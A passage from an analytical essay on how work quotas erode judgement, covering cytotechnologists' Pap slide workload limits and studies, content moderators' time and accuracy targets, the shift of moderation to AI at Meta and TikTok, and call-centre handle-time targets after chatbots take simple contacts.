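These machines can help. Imaging Technology News reported on an Australian study of samples from 55,164 women, in which technologists using the ThinPrep system found 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 women than with conventional Pap tests. (Some of that gain may have come from the newer way of preparing the slides.)

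But the FDA also accepted much higher limits for slides read with the machines. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, these were 200 slides a day for the ThinPrep system and 170 for the FocalPoint. Both numbers came from the manufacturers' clinical trials, where most technologists screened for only part of the day. The trial reports converted each person's hourly rate into an eight-hour rate.

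Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a professional task force on the subject, shows how much this inflated the figures. The fastest technologist in the ThinPrep trial had a reported average of 230 slides a day but screened for only 4.2 hours a day, so the actual number was about 120. At the one site where technologists screened for nearly a full day, 7.8 hours, the average was 109. In the FocalPoint trial, none of the 12 technologists with reported data averaged more than five hours of screening a day. The highest reported figure there, 172, corresponds to about 104 actual slides.

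Extrapolating like this to a full day assumes that people work as well in the eighth hour as in the second. Elsheikh cites evidence that most technologists become less accurate after four hours, so the trials mainly measured them during their more accurate hours. More fundamentally, Birdsong points out that the instructions supplied with the machines contain no data on how many abnormalities a technologist misses at different workloads. The FDA had evidence of how fast people could work for a few hours, but not of whether they could still find disease at 200 slides a day.

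Elsheikh also calculated how much time the limit leaves for examining each slide. Eight hours divided by 200 slides is 144 seconds per slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and using the laboratory's computer system takes 43. That leaves the technologist 53 seconds to examine 22 fields. The other 91 seconds don't shrink when the target rises.

| Slides in eight hours | Seconds per slide | Seconds left for all 22 fields | Seconds per field |
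|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 197 | 9.0 |
| 150 | 192 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 144 | 53 | 2.4 |

Doubling the number of slides halves the total time per slide but cuts the time spent looking at each one by 73%. In any job where each item needs some fixed handling, a higher quota will reduce the time for judgement by a larger share than the total time per item, because judgement is the only part workers can shorten. The calculation allows no time for breaks or full reviews, which would leave even less time for looking. The trials left out computer time, and even then a technologist screening 200 slides a day would have had only 4.3 seconds per field.

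### Two teams that sped up in steps

PA Labs in Indianapolis read about 90,000 Pap slides a year, all with the ThinPrep system. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) investigated how fast the lab's technologists could work without becoming significantly less accurate. They relieved three technologists, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, of all other duties for eight weeks. The technologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, they tried to go about 15% faster still. The researchers stressed that the 15% increase was an expectation, not a quota, and set no minimum. Colleagues outside the study then read every slide again.

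Levi and colleagues repeated the design over six weeks with three technologists who used the FocalPoint system at another laboratory. The table compares the first and last phases of each study. It uses the figures Elsheikh and colleagues published for their own study and the ones Elsheikh gives for Levi's.

| | ThinPrep study, usual speed | ThinPrep study, fastest | FocalPoint study, usual speed | FocalPoint study, fastest |
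|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |

The false-negative fraction is the share of abnormal slides that the technologists missed. Elsheikh's presentation describes Levi's change as a 60% increase, which can't be right, since 6.9% is almost seven times 1%. Levi's published figures are also 1% and 6.9%, so the 60% is presumably a slip.

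The Indianapolis data are also inconsistent. The three technologists' separate counts for the last phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, but the combined results list 300 abnormal slides and a rate of 8.3%. With the technologists' counts, the drop from 10.4% is slightly smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance.

The rate of abnormal reports may have fallen because the women tested in the last two weeks were healthier, because the technologists raised fewer false alarms, or because they missed abnormal cells. To help separate these explanations, we can look at the doubtful slides, which the laboratory had tested for high-risk HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. At the usual speed, 47.6% of them were positive, compared with 58.6% at the fastest speed. If the technologists had kept the same standard and the women were just healthier, this share would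 have no obvious reason to rise. The technologists were probably reporting only the more suspicious-looking cells.

Elsheikh takes this as evidence that the missed abnormalities were real. Some probably were, but the percentages suggest that most of the lost reports were of slides without HPV, which are less worrying. Per 1,000 slides, doubtful reports with HPV fell from about 32 to 29, while those without it fell from 35 to 20. The HPV results are good evidence that the technologists raised their threshold, but weaker evidence of how much disease they missed as a result.

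The second reading is more direct evidence because it checks the same slides. Colleagues found 11 missed abnormalities from the first phase and 21 from the last. With numbers this small, the increase in the false-negative fraction was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.08), although Elsheikh (2015) later described it as significant.

Elsheikh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that rereading finds only about 30% of the abnormalities that the first reader missed. If so, the technologists found almost 90% of abnormal slides at their usual speed and about 80% at their fastest. The researchers also tripled the number of misses to allow for this and reported that the difference then became highly significant, but this isn't legitimate because multiplying the estimate adds no evidence. Levi's result is stronger. According to Elsheikh, it includes only misses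 of low-grade changes or worse, and the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The technologists in Indianapolis reported low-grade changes, which are relatively easy to recognise, about as often as before (1.9% of slides, then 1.8%). High-grade reports fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, but with only 24 such slides in each phase, the drop could easily be due to chance.

### What the technologists gave up

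Elsheikh and colleagues interviewed the three technologists four days after the study ended. The technologists had enjoyed the first phase, when they worked at normal speed without having to recheck paperwork, and said they could work like that routinely. They said they could not keep up the pace of the later phases.

Nobody had set the screeners a quota, but they set one for themselves, and two of them used a timer to keep to it. They stopped glancing just outside the 22 fields the machine had picked, although the laboratory normally encouraged this and it was their main chance of catching something the machine had missed. They ignored subtle signs that would usually have made them review the whole slide, and they stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or had been two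 slides earlier. They felt guilty that they thought less about the patients, and they became unfriendly to their coworkers.

This closely resembles the rising threshold for checking in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model. The weak point seems to have been the quick look at the 22 fields. Elsheikh and colleagues cite another study in which most missed abnormalities had been visible in at least one of the 22 fields, so the technologist had missed them while looking at an area the machine had correctly selected.

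The three technologists had time to spare in the last phase. They ran out of slides before the end of the shift, and their average screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day. They could have used the remaining half-hour or so to read the same slides more slowly, but they rushed to meet the target, even though there was no penalty for missing it.

Six technologists is a small sample, and six to eight weeks may be too short for people to adapt, as patent examiners seem to do over several years. The Indianapolis technologists also knew that colleagues would reread every slide, which may have made them less careful than if they had been the last check. On the other hand, nobody's job depended on meeting the target. Elsheikh argues that more studies like this are hard to do because few laboratories can spare three or four technologists for months.

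Older comparisons of the ThinPrep system with reading by eye fit the same pattern. In a review by Renshaw and others that Elsheikh describes, the system consistently helped technologists find more high-grade changes at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not at higher rates. The laboratories differed in more than speed, so the threshold is only approximate. Still, the review suggests that a laboratory can use the system to find more disease or to read many more slides, but that it stops finding more disease if it raises the number of slides too far.

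### Counting slides by the work they take

By 2010 laboratories were counting slides in different ways. Some supervisors were also not setting personal limits, as the law required. In July of that year the FDA told laboratories to use a weighted count:

- A slide on which the technologist looks only at the machine's fields counts as 0.5.
- A slide that the technologist reads in full without the machine counts as 1.
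- A slide that gets both the quick look and a full review counts as 1.5.

The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. A technologist can therefore read 200 slides only if none of them needs a full review. The FDA added that laboratories should never use this maximum as a performance target.

The weights measure work better than a plain count does, but they give technologists an incentive to do fewer full reviews. A full review triples what a slide counts toward the limit, so technologists who do fewer of them may legally read more slides. With a limit of 100, a technologist who fully reviews 20% of slides can read 143 a day, while one who fully reviews 3%, a rate that Elsheikh and colleagues found in an Irish study, can read 189.

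The weighted limit would also have allowed both speed-ups. The figures in the next table are calculated from the slide counts and full-review rates in the two studies.

| | Usual speed, weighted count | Fastest speed, weighted count | Increase in slides | Increase in weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep study | 66 | 83 | 35% | 26% |
| FocalPoint study | 67 | 79 | 49% | 17% |

In the FocalPoint study, technologists read 50% more slides, but their official workload would have risen by only a sixth because they did far fewer full reviews. A supervisor who watched only this weighted count would have seen a modest increase, well within the legal limit.

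In September 2011 Elsheikh's task force, set up by the American Society of Cytopathology, published recommendations that deal with both problems. It recommended that the average weighted count in a laboratory not exceed 70 a day, and that technologists fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turns out to be abnormal, whichever is higher. Elsheikh gives the example of a technologist who reads 100 slides and fully reviews 20 of them. The 80 quick looks count as 40 and the 20 full reviews as 30, for a total of 70.

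In both studies, the weighted counts were below the task force's recommended average of 70 at the usual speed. At the fastest speed they were above it but still within the legal limit. This isn't independent confirmation of the recommendation, since the task force relied partly on these studies and its chair led one of them.

The floor on full reviews would have worked less reliably. In the FocalPoint study, 10.5% of slides were abnormal at the fastest speed, so the floor would have been 21%, and the technologists fully reviewed only 19%. In Indianapolis the floor would have been 16.6%, and the technologists were still above it at 20.1%. Because the floor depends partly on how many abnormal slides technologists find, those who hurry and find fewer have to do fewer full reviews. The fixed 15% minimum limits this reduction, but no floor can ensure that technologists do full reviews carefully.

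The task force also recommended at most seven hours of Pap screening in an eight-hour shift, with two paid 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. It advised that technologists rest during the breaks instead of doing data entry. It also recommended that future workload studies count hours actually worked instead of extrapolating from short days.

The number of laboratories that exceeded these levels is uncertain. In a survey Elsheikh presents, 88% of laboratories outside hospitals averaged 120 slides a day or fewer with the machines, and all the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer. About a quarter of the laboratories outside hospitals fully reviewed less than 15% of slides. The survey covered only about 5% of US technologists, and the large commercial laboratories, where high targets seem most likely, hardly took part.

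Gutierrez later proposed giving each technologist personal weights. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had timed 102 technologists, and the median time for a slide read in full without the machine's fields was close to the 4.8 minutes that the law implies. Under the proposal, the imaging system would start everyone on median weights and then adjust them to each person's speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would be fairer to people who are slow for good reasons. But a technologist who started to hurry would get a lower weight per slide and so be allowed to read more slides. A safe limit depends on how long people need to read a slide, which their recorded times don't measure. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the timing study, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

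Even a good weighted count can come to allow too many slides as patients change. Birdsong expected HPV vaccination to make abnormal slides rarer, and cited research suggesting that people detect less disease when it is less common. A workload that is safe when one slide in ten is abnormal may therefore be unsafe when only one in thirty is.

### An AI system with more cases and more findings

In 2024 the FDA cleared Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which photographs the whole slide, uses an AI algorithm to analyse the cells and shows the technologist a gallery of the relevant ones. On the system's web page, Hologic advertises that AI-guided review increases "workload potential" because each slide counts as only 0.5 of a slide toward the daily limit, a weight the FDA introduced as a safety measure.

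The best evidence that technologists can safely read more slides with this system comes from ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas that introduced the AI system in August 2024. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed 512,177 Pap tests from January 2023 to March 2025 in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*. After the system was introduced, the average number of cases each technologist reviewed a day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. The number of technologists the laboratory needed each day fell from 10.4 to 8.1, and negative results were ready about 14 hours sooner.

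Abnormal findings rose over the same period, whereas they had fallen when the technologists in the earlier studies sped up. The share of tests with doubtful cells or worse increased from 4.9% to 6.4%. Doubtful cells accounted for most of this increase, but low-grade changes also rose, from 1.3% to 1.7%, as did the most serious group, from 0.5% to 0.6%.

A likely reason for the difference is that the new system reduced the time each case needs, which is L in Naito's capacity condition. In the earlier studies the equipment stayed the same, and people could speed up only by looking less. The AI system shows the relevant cells together on a screen, and the technologist no longer has to fetch and align glass slides, which took 48 of the 91 seconds of fixed work in Elsheikh's calculation.

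An earlier experiment at the same laboratory supports this. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, split 1,500 cases between two pairs of technologists and pathologists, who reviewed each case with both the older ThinPrep system and the AI system, at least two weeks apart. The average review took 138 seconds with ThinPrep and 70 with the AI system. Of 87 cases the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, reviewers identified 66 with ThinPrep and 74 with the AI system. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the faster reviews missed more.

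The reviewers also called more cases abnormal with the AI, 10.0% against 6.3%, and they agreed less often with the laboratory's original negative results (92.0% against 96.1%). Either they were raising more false alarms or they were finding disease the laboratory had missed. Murphy and colleagues used the original diagnosis as the correct answer, so their experiment can't show which.

Weatherhead and colleagues face the same problem on a larger scale. They didn't compare the results with biopsies, which would have shown, independently of the screeners' opinions, which women had disease. They acknowledge this, and add that some of the increase in detection may reflect a learning curve. One of the five authors works for Hologic, as do two of the earlier experiment's eight authors. An independent study with biopsies would be much more convincing, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the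 results.

The increase in speed also differed greatly between two groups of technologists. Weatherhead and colleagues followed eight people who worked at the laboratory both before and after the change. Four were experienced, and their daily cases rose by about 11% on average. The other four were newer and screened only Pap tests, and their daily cases roughly doubled. One went from 61.1 cases a day to 122.5. New staff would have become faster with the old system too, so the AI doesn't account for all of that increase. The experienced group had other duties, some of them still at the microscope, which may explain their smaller gain.

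The technologists in Dallas reviewed about 95 cases a day, and nobody asked them to speed up in steps, so a laboratory can't use the study to decide how far to raise a target with the new system. The study didn't test 150 cases a day, for example, though 150 quick looks would be legal because they count as only 75 under the weighted count. Hologic (2024) still tells laboratories, in its instructions for the AI system, to set an individual workload limit for each person who uses it.

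### New York's proposal to raise its limit

New York State's limit is stricter than the federal one. A technologist there may examine at most 80 Pap slides a day, and fewer if they spend less than eight hours examining slides, not counting breaks or other duties. The laboratory director can raise a technologist's limit to as many as 96, but only in writing and on the basis of that person's experience, documented accuracy and results in proficiency tests.

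In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed raising the general limit to 100 slides (*Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). The proposal would keep the adjustment for hours, so someone who examines slides for six and a half hours, a realistic amount for a full shift, could read 81 instead of 65. It would also delete the special procedure for going up to 96, because the new limit would be higher. Directors would still have to set each technologist's limit from that person's measured performance, review it at least every six months, and have a second person re-examine 10% of the slides that technologists report as negative.

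The state accepted comments until 4 September 2026, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*, and doesn't appear to have adopted the higher limit by early December. The laboratory regulations that the center announced as adopted on 2 September are separate and mainly cover permits and directors' qualifications.

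## Content moderation: seconds per post and an accuracy target

Social networks employ moderators to decide whether posts break their rules, and usually give them two targets, a throughput quota and a minimum accuracy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure, so an employer who also measures accuracy should get more careful checks. Moderators' accounts suggest that the accuracy target helps less than one might hope.

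### How a post reaches a moderator

In a typical process outlined by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, automated systems first compare uploaded videos and text with a database to catch copies of material the service already knows to be forbidden. For new material, services use classifiers, which are programs trained on earlier decisions, to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. A service can remove clear violations automatically and send doubtful posts to a moderator.

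Moderators also handle user reports and appeals from people whose posts the service has removed. Without user reports, moderators would rarely see violations that the classifier missed. Because machines sort the posts first, the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing, according to *Inside content moderation* (2025), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet.

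Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, describes a case that went through almost every stage. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. A news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook, and the automated systems of Facebook's owner, Meta, flagged it 45 times. One moderator decided that the video broke the rule against incitement, but another decided that it didn't. Meta's policy experts agreed with the second moderator, as did the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review some of its decisions.

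### Nineteen seconds and 95%

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. The moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to *Judgement call* (2025), the University of Queensland's news release about the study. That is about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks.

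A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. Moderators there watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* also describes a site where moderators had to watch two streams of content at once.

The Indian moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, as Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas explain in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), a shorter article about their research. Employers usually measure accuracy by having an auditor decide a sample of the moderator's items again and calculating the share on which the two agree. At 1,500 items a shift, a moderator who scores 95% makes about 75 decisions that an auditor would disagree with.

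A small sample makes the score partly a matter of luck. If an auditor rechecked a hypothetical 50 decisions a week, three disagreements would put the moderator at 94%, below the target. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run would miss the target in 46% of weeks by chance alone. Moderators this close to the target have good reason to avoid posts on which reasonable people disagree, such as the video from Pakistan, where any auditor would have had to mark one of the two moderators wrong.

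But the same auditor would see fewer than one in a hundred of the moderator's decisions, so hurrying over any single post carries very little risk for the moderator. Most posts may also be easy, so a moderator could get most of the hard ones wrong and still score well.

### The shortcuts moderators take

Chatterjee and colleagues also watched some of the moderators work over shared screens, and saw them pick the items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones.

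The number of steps an action took also influenced decisions. A 28-year-old woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps. Reducing a post's visibility, which moderators call de-ranking, took four. She said she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took, and she skipped posts flagged for it. Posts that needed de-ranking, such as impersonations, therefore often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

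According to the university's news release, the same design had a different result on some platforms, where moderators were more likely to remove a post when they should have de-ranked it. Both accounts can be true, since a hurried moderator can avoid the four steps of de-ranking either by leaving the post for somebody else or by removing it in two steps.

A few extra clicks matter when the whole decision takes 19 seconds. If each step takes three seconds, the four steps for de-ranking leave 7 seconds for judgement, while the two for removal leave 13. Fixed handling time also reduced the time left for judgement with the Pap slides.

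Moderators also relied on automatic flags. One moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every word the software highlighted in yellow from profiles, and Chatterjee and colleagues watched her delete the words without considering the context. The software is supposed to point out possible violations so that a person can decide whether, for example, a word is part of a joke, but she treated every flag as a final decision. The queue often showed a post without the conversation around it, which made context even harder to consider.

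Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short personal list of dos and don'ts that covered the unambiguous violations. This is a sensible way to work with 19 seconds per post, but such a list can't settle the ambiguous posts, which are the main reason to employ people.

Patent examiners and cytotechnologists save time by letting an item through, but a moderator who sees a highlighted word in a post saves time by deleting the post. Time pressure can therefore lead to wrongful removals as well as missed violations. Measuring how long each choice takes is probably the best first step in predicting which errors a quota will produce.

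### How much 16 interviews can establish

Sixteen interviews can show that these shortcuts exist and why moderators take them. The evidence on both points is fairly strong because the researchers watched some of the behaviour directly and because admitting to it doesn't make a moderator look good.

The interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are, even in India, or how many wrong decisions they cause. Chatterjee and colleagues also had no comparison group with a lower quota. Some moderators might delete highlighted words without thinking even if they had a minute for each, because their supervisors told them to or the work is monotonous.

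Job insecurity could also explain part of the behaviour. One freelance moderator's work group was told that people who couldn't meet the targets "may leave". Many moderators in the study were recent graduates who hoped for a career in technology and were unlikely to complain. The work is also easy to move to another country, as Mark Graham of the labour research project Fairwork told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). The same 19 seconds might do less harm in a secure job, where people could miss the target on a difficult day without risking their jobs.

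### Difficult posts take longer

A quota based on an average doesn't account for some posts being harder to judge than others. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, measured how much longer people take when a decision is difficult. He recruited 1,854 American adults online, not professional moderators, and gave them a policy resembling Twitter's. Each person saw 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy. The posts varied at random in topic, slurs, swearing, user identity and number of reactions.

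Davidson analysed 29,664 pairs, after dropping those that people judged in under a second or over two minutes. Fifteen pairs for each of 1,854 people makes only 27,810, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Decisions took a median of 11.2 seconds and an average of 15.1. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40% of the median. They were fastest when one post contained a racist or homophobic term and the other was innocuous.

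He then gave the same pairs to three AI models that write out their reasoning before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The models also wrote much more when the two posts had the same slur or none. Across all pairs, when a model's reasoning was one standard deviation longer, people took just over one second longer. The same pairs therefore tended to be difficult for both people and models, but the relationship was weak, and the length of a model's reasoning would be a poor guide to how long a person needs for a particular post.

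Participants in the experiment had to say which of two posts was worse, and only this made the choice hard when both contained the same racist slur. A moderator who sees the posts separately can quickly remove both. Still, the experiment shows that people slow down when the most obvious cue doesn't settle the question and they have to consider the context, as a moderator must with a joke or a quotation. Meta funded the research through a grant, and OpenAI provided free use of its models.

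A fixed time per post probably harms review most for the posts that automation can't settle. A moderator with an average to meet can save seconds on easy posts and spend them on hard ones, but this stops working as classifiers take over the easy posts. Davidson suggests that unusually long reasoning by a model could serve as a signal to send a post to a person. That seems like a good idea, but a platform that does this should also raise the time allowed per post, since it would be deliberately selecting posts that take longer to review.

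### What appeals reveal about errors

The best-known estimate of moderators' errors comes from Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business, who calculated in 2020 that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 a day. He applied a 10% error rate to the roughly three million posts they reviewed daily, since Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that they made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten. The estimate was reasonable at the time, though it applied one rough rate to every kind of post. Meta has since changed its moderation workforce and rules, so the estimate is now of historical interest.

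Newer figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions. According to the European Commission, users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal procedures by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Maynard calculates from the platforms' reports that, in the second half of 2025, they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided. This figure excludes platforms that didn't report outcomes, such as Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints.

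Users can also go to a body independent of the platform. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved.

The reversal rate doesn't closely track the error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have been treated unfairly, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives about 67 appeals and should reverse 20. Its reversal rate is then about 30%, although its error rate is 5%. Under other assumptions about who appeals, the same reversal rate would correspond to a very different error rate.

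A high reversal rate shows that many wrong decisions reach users before anyone corrects them. If the reversals are mostly right, nearly 50 million is a minimum for the number of mistakes, since some people never appeal. But moderators may decide appeals in a hurry too, so some reversals could be errors themselves. Machines also made many of the original decisions, and these totals don't separate hurried moderators from unhurried ones, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from quotas.

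Appeals against removals also leave out violations that stayed online. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers some of these because the centre, an independent body in Dublin, accepts disputes about posts that platforms left up. Courthouse News reports that the centre received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, and that it found platforms repeatedly leaving up hateful content and deleting legitimate posts. But people who complain to such a centre are even less typical than those who appeal to the platform.

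New DSA rules may produce better data. They require platforms to report the outcomes of appeals, the accuracy of their automated tools and the number of moderators they employ, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Researchers could then check whether more decisions are reversed on appeal at platforms that cut staff. To isolate the effect of a quota, they would also need to know how long moderators had for each decision.

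### Fewer moderators and more AI

Meta and TikTok have been replacing moderators with AI. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). A year later, layoffs at TikTok and Meta were affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). The companies were also moving some of the work elsewhere.

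TikTok points out that automation already does most of its moderation. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The rest could still be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months. The percentage covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't account for violations that nobody found or for videos removed by mistake.

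Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation firms over the next few years and would introduce AI systems where they consistently outperformed its current methods. It reported that in early tests the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also argued that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to handling scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

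Language models have replaced about half of Meta's requests for human moderation, and the company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content, according to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, but the company disputes that cost is the reason. In November 2026 Meta said its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

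That is a modest improvement. If moderators get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI gets about 9 wrong. And if the moderators in Meta's comparison worked at their usual pace, the result shows only that the AI beats people who have seconds to judge each post. A platform deciding whether to keep people for its hardest cases would want to know how the AI compares with moderators who have enough time. The Decoder notes that the models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers. They may have learned some of the reviewers' shortcuts, such as removing a post that only needed to be made less visible.

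Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the change has gone badly, and that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. One described the remaining moderators as "skeleton teams", and some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). These are the views of a few anonymous employees during mass layoffs, and Meta rejects them. But cutting a team by two-thirds is safe only if the AI also cuts its work by about two-thirds, measured in hours rather than posts, because the remaining posts may take longer to review.

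The cuts also reached contractors in Kenya. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract for "content and data annotation" (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). Annotation means labelling material, often to train AI, so it's unclear how many of these workers moderated live posts. According to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026), Sama said it had tried to save the jobs in talks with Meta and that such changes in clients' programmes are common in the industry. By November Sama was closing down and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

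### What moderators want changed

UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty in six countries. Many said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay, a much stronger incentive to hurry than any in the Pap slide studies, where technologists rushed to meet a target with no money attached. A moderator in Colombia said managers "tell us to increase speed" and then take away bonuses from people who miss a quality standard that changes every month.

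The quotas also discouraged moderators from using tools meant to protect them. Some platforms blur disturbing images, but moderators often turned the blurring off because it hid details they needed to label images correctly, and their scores dropped when they left it on. Two moderators had a setting that kept the worst content out of their queue, but when they used it, they received few or no tasks and no pay for that time.

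UNI Global Union wants companies to abolish unrealistic quotas and have people rather than software evaluate performance. It also wants no productivity targets for the most disturbing content, and strict limits on how long moderators spend on it. The outsourcing firms reply that they look after their staff. Telus, for example, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it offers unlimited wellness breaks. Breaks are less useful if moderators have to make up the missed items afterwards.

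The case for targets is that platforms receive enormous numbers of posts and that delay does harm. Users shared the Pakistani speech around 20,000 times. If it had been a real incitement to violence, every extra hour in a queue would have mattered. People whose posts were wrongly removed also wait for someone to review their appeals. A platform that dropped its quotas without hiring anyone would probably get longer queues. Targets can also divide the work fairly, but don't always. One moderator in Portugal said the evening shift had far more content and fewer people than the morning shift, so some workers handled three or four times as much as others.

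The union's survey is mainly about health. It gives a good reason to stop rushing moderators through violent videos, but it's weaker evidence that the union's proposals would improve decisions. Exempting the most disturbing content from quotas would help moderators who watch beheadings, but a moderator deciding whether an insult is a joke would still have 19 seconds. Graphic posts are often easy to classify, and many posts that need more thought aren't graphic.

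Chatterjee and colleagues propose changes that would help with those posts. Platforms could require the same number of steps for every action, give moderators a rulebook they can search quickly, and create separate queues for different kinds of violation. Separate queues would also let employers allow more time for impersonation or satire than for spam. Equalising the steps looks like the best place to start, since it costs little and would remove a reason to choose the wrong action even if the quota stayed the same.

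## Customer service: handle-time targets after chatbots take the easy calls

A call centre usually sets its time target as an average over all the contacts an agent handles. When a chatbot takes most of the quick contacts, an unchanged target becomes much stricter. The same happens to content moderators when classifiers take over the easy posts, but the effect is easier to calculate in customer service.

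### What call centres measure and reward

For phone calls, average handle time normally includes the time an agent spends talking, keeping the customer on hold and writing notes afterwards. First-contact resolution is the share of enquiries that an agent settles the first time the customer gets in touch. The transfer rate is the share of contacts that an agent passes to another agent or team.

The phone system records handle time directly, but resolution is harder to measure because a customer who has given up looks much like one whose problem is solved.

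Employers tie pay to these numbers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a large American software company whose support agents typically earn an hourly wage plus bonuses, usually for chats per hour and the share of chats they resolve. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

Rewarding resolution as well as speed is a sensible answer to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. But the company also used outsourcing firms, which didn't consistently record the quality of every agent's chats, while the records of handle time and chats per hour covered everyone. This made it hard for agents to earn a bonus for resolutions that weren't recorded.

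Outsourcing contracts also create incentives. A firm paid a fixed price per contact earns more from short contacts, while a firm paid by the minute earns more from long ones. Paying per resolved enquiry rewards the result, but the client and the firm then have to agree on what counts as resolved.

### What happens to the average

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contacts, of which 7,000 are simple and take 4 minutes each, and 3,000 are hard and take 15 minutes each. The company uses the average, 7.3 minutes, as its target. It then introduces a chatbot that resolves 90% of the simple contacts and 20% of the hard ones.

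| | Before the chatbot | Left for people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contacts | 7,000 | 700 |
| Hard contacts | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| All contacts | 10,000 | 3,100 |
| Share that are hard | 30% | 77% |
| Hours of work | 1,217 | 647 |
| Average handle time | 7.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

The chatbot handles 69% of the contacts, but these account for only 47% of the work. If the company keeps the 7.3-minute target and the simple contacts still take 4 minutes, agents have about 8.3 minutes for a hard case that needs 15.

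A manager who staffs by the number of contacts makes the same mistake. With 69% fewer contacts, the manager keeps 31% of the old hours. That leaves 377 hours for 647 hours of work, or 58% of the time needed. Both errors come from assuming that a contact still takes 7.3 minutes, so agents who meet the old target will just about clear the queue, and the manager's dashboard will show no problem.

The same arithmetic applies to an outsourcing firm that agreed on a price per contact before the chatbot arrived. Each contact now takes 71% more work for the same fee, so the firm loses money unless it renegotiates or hurries its agents.

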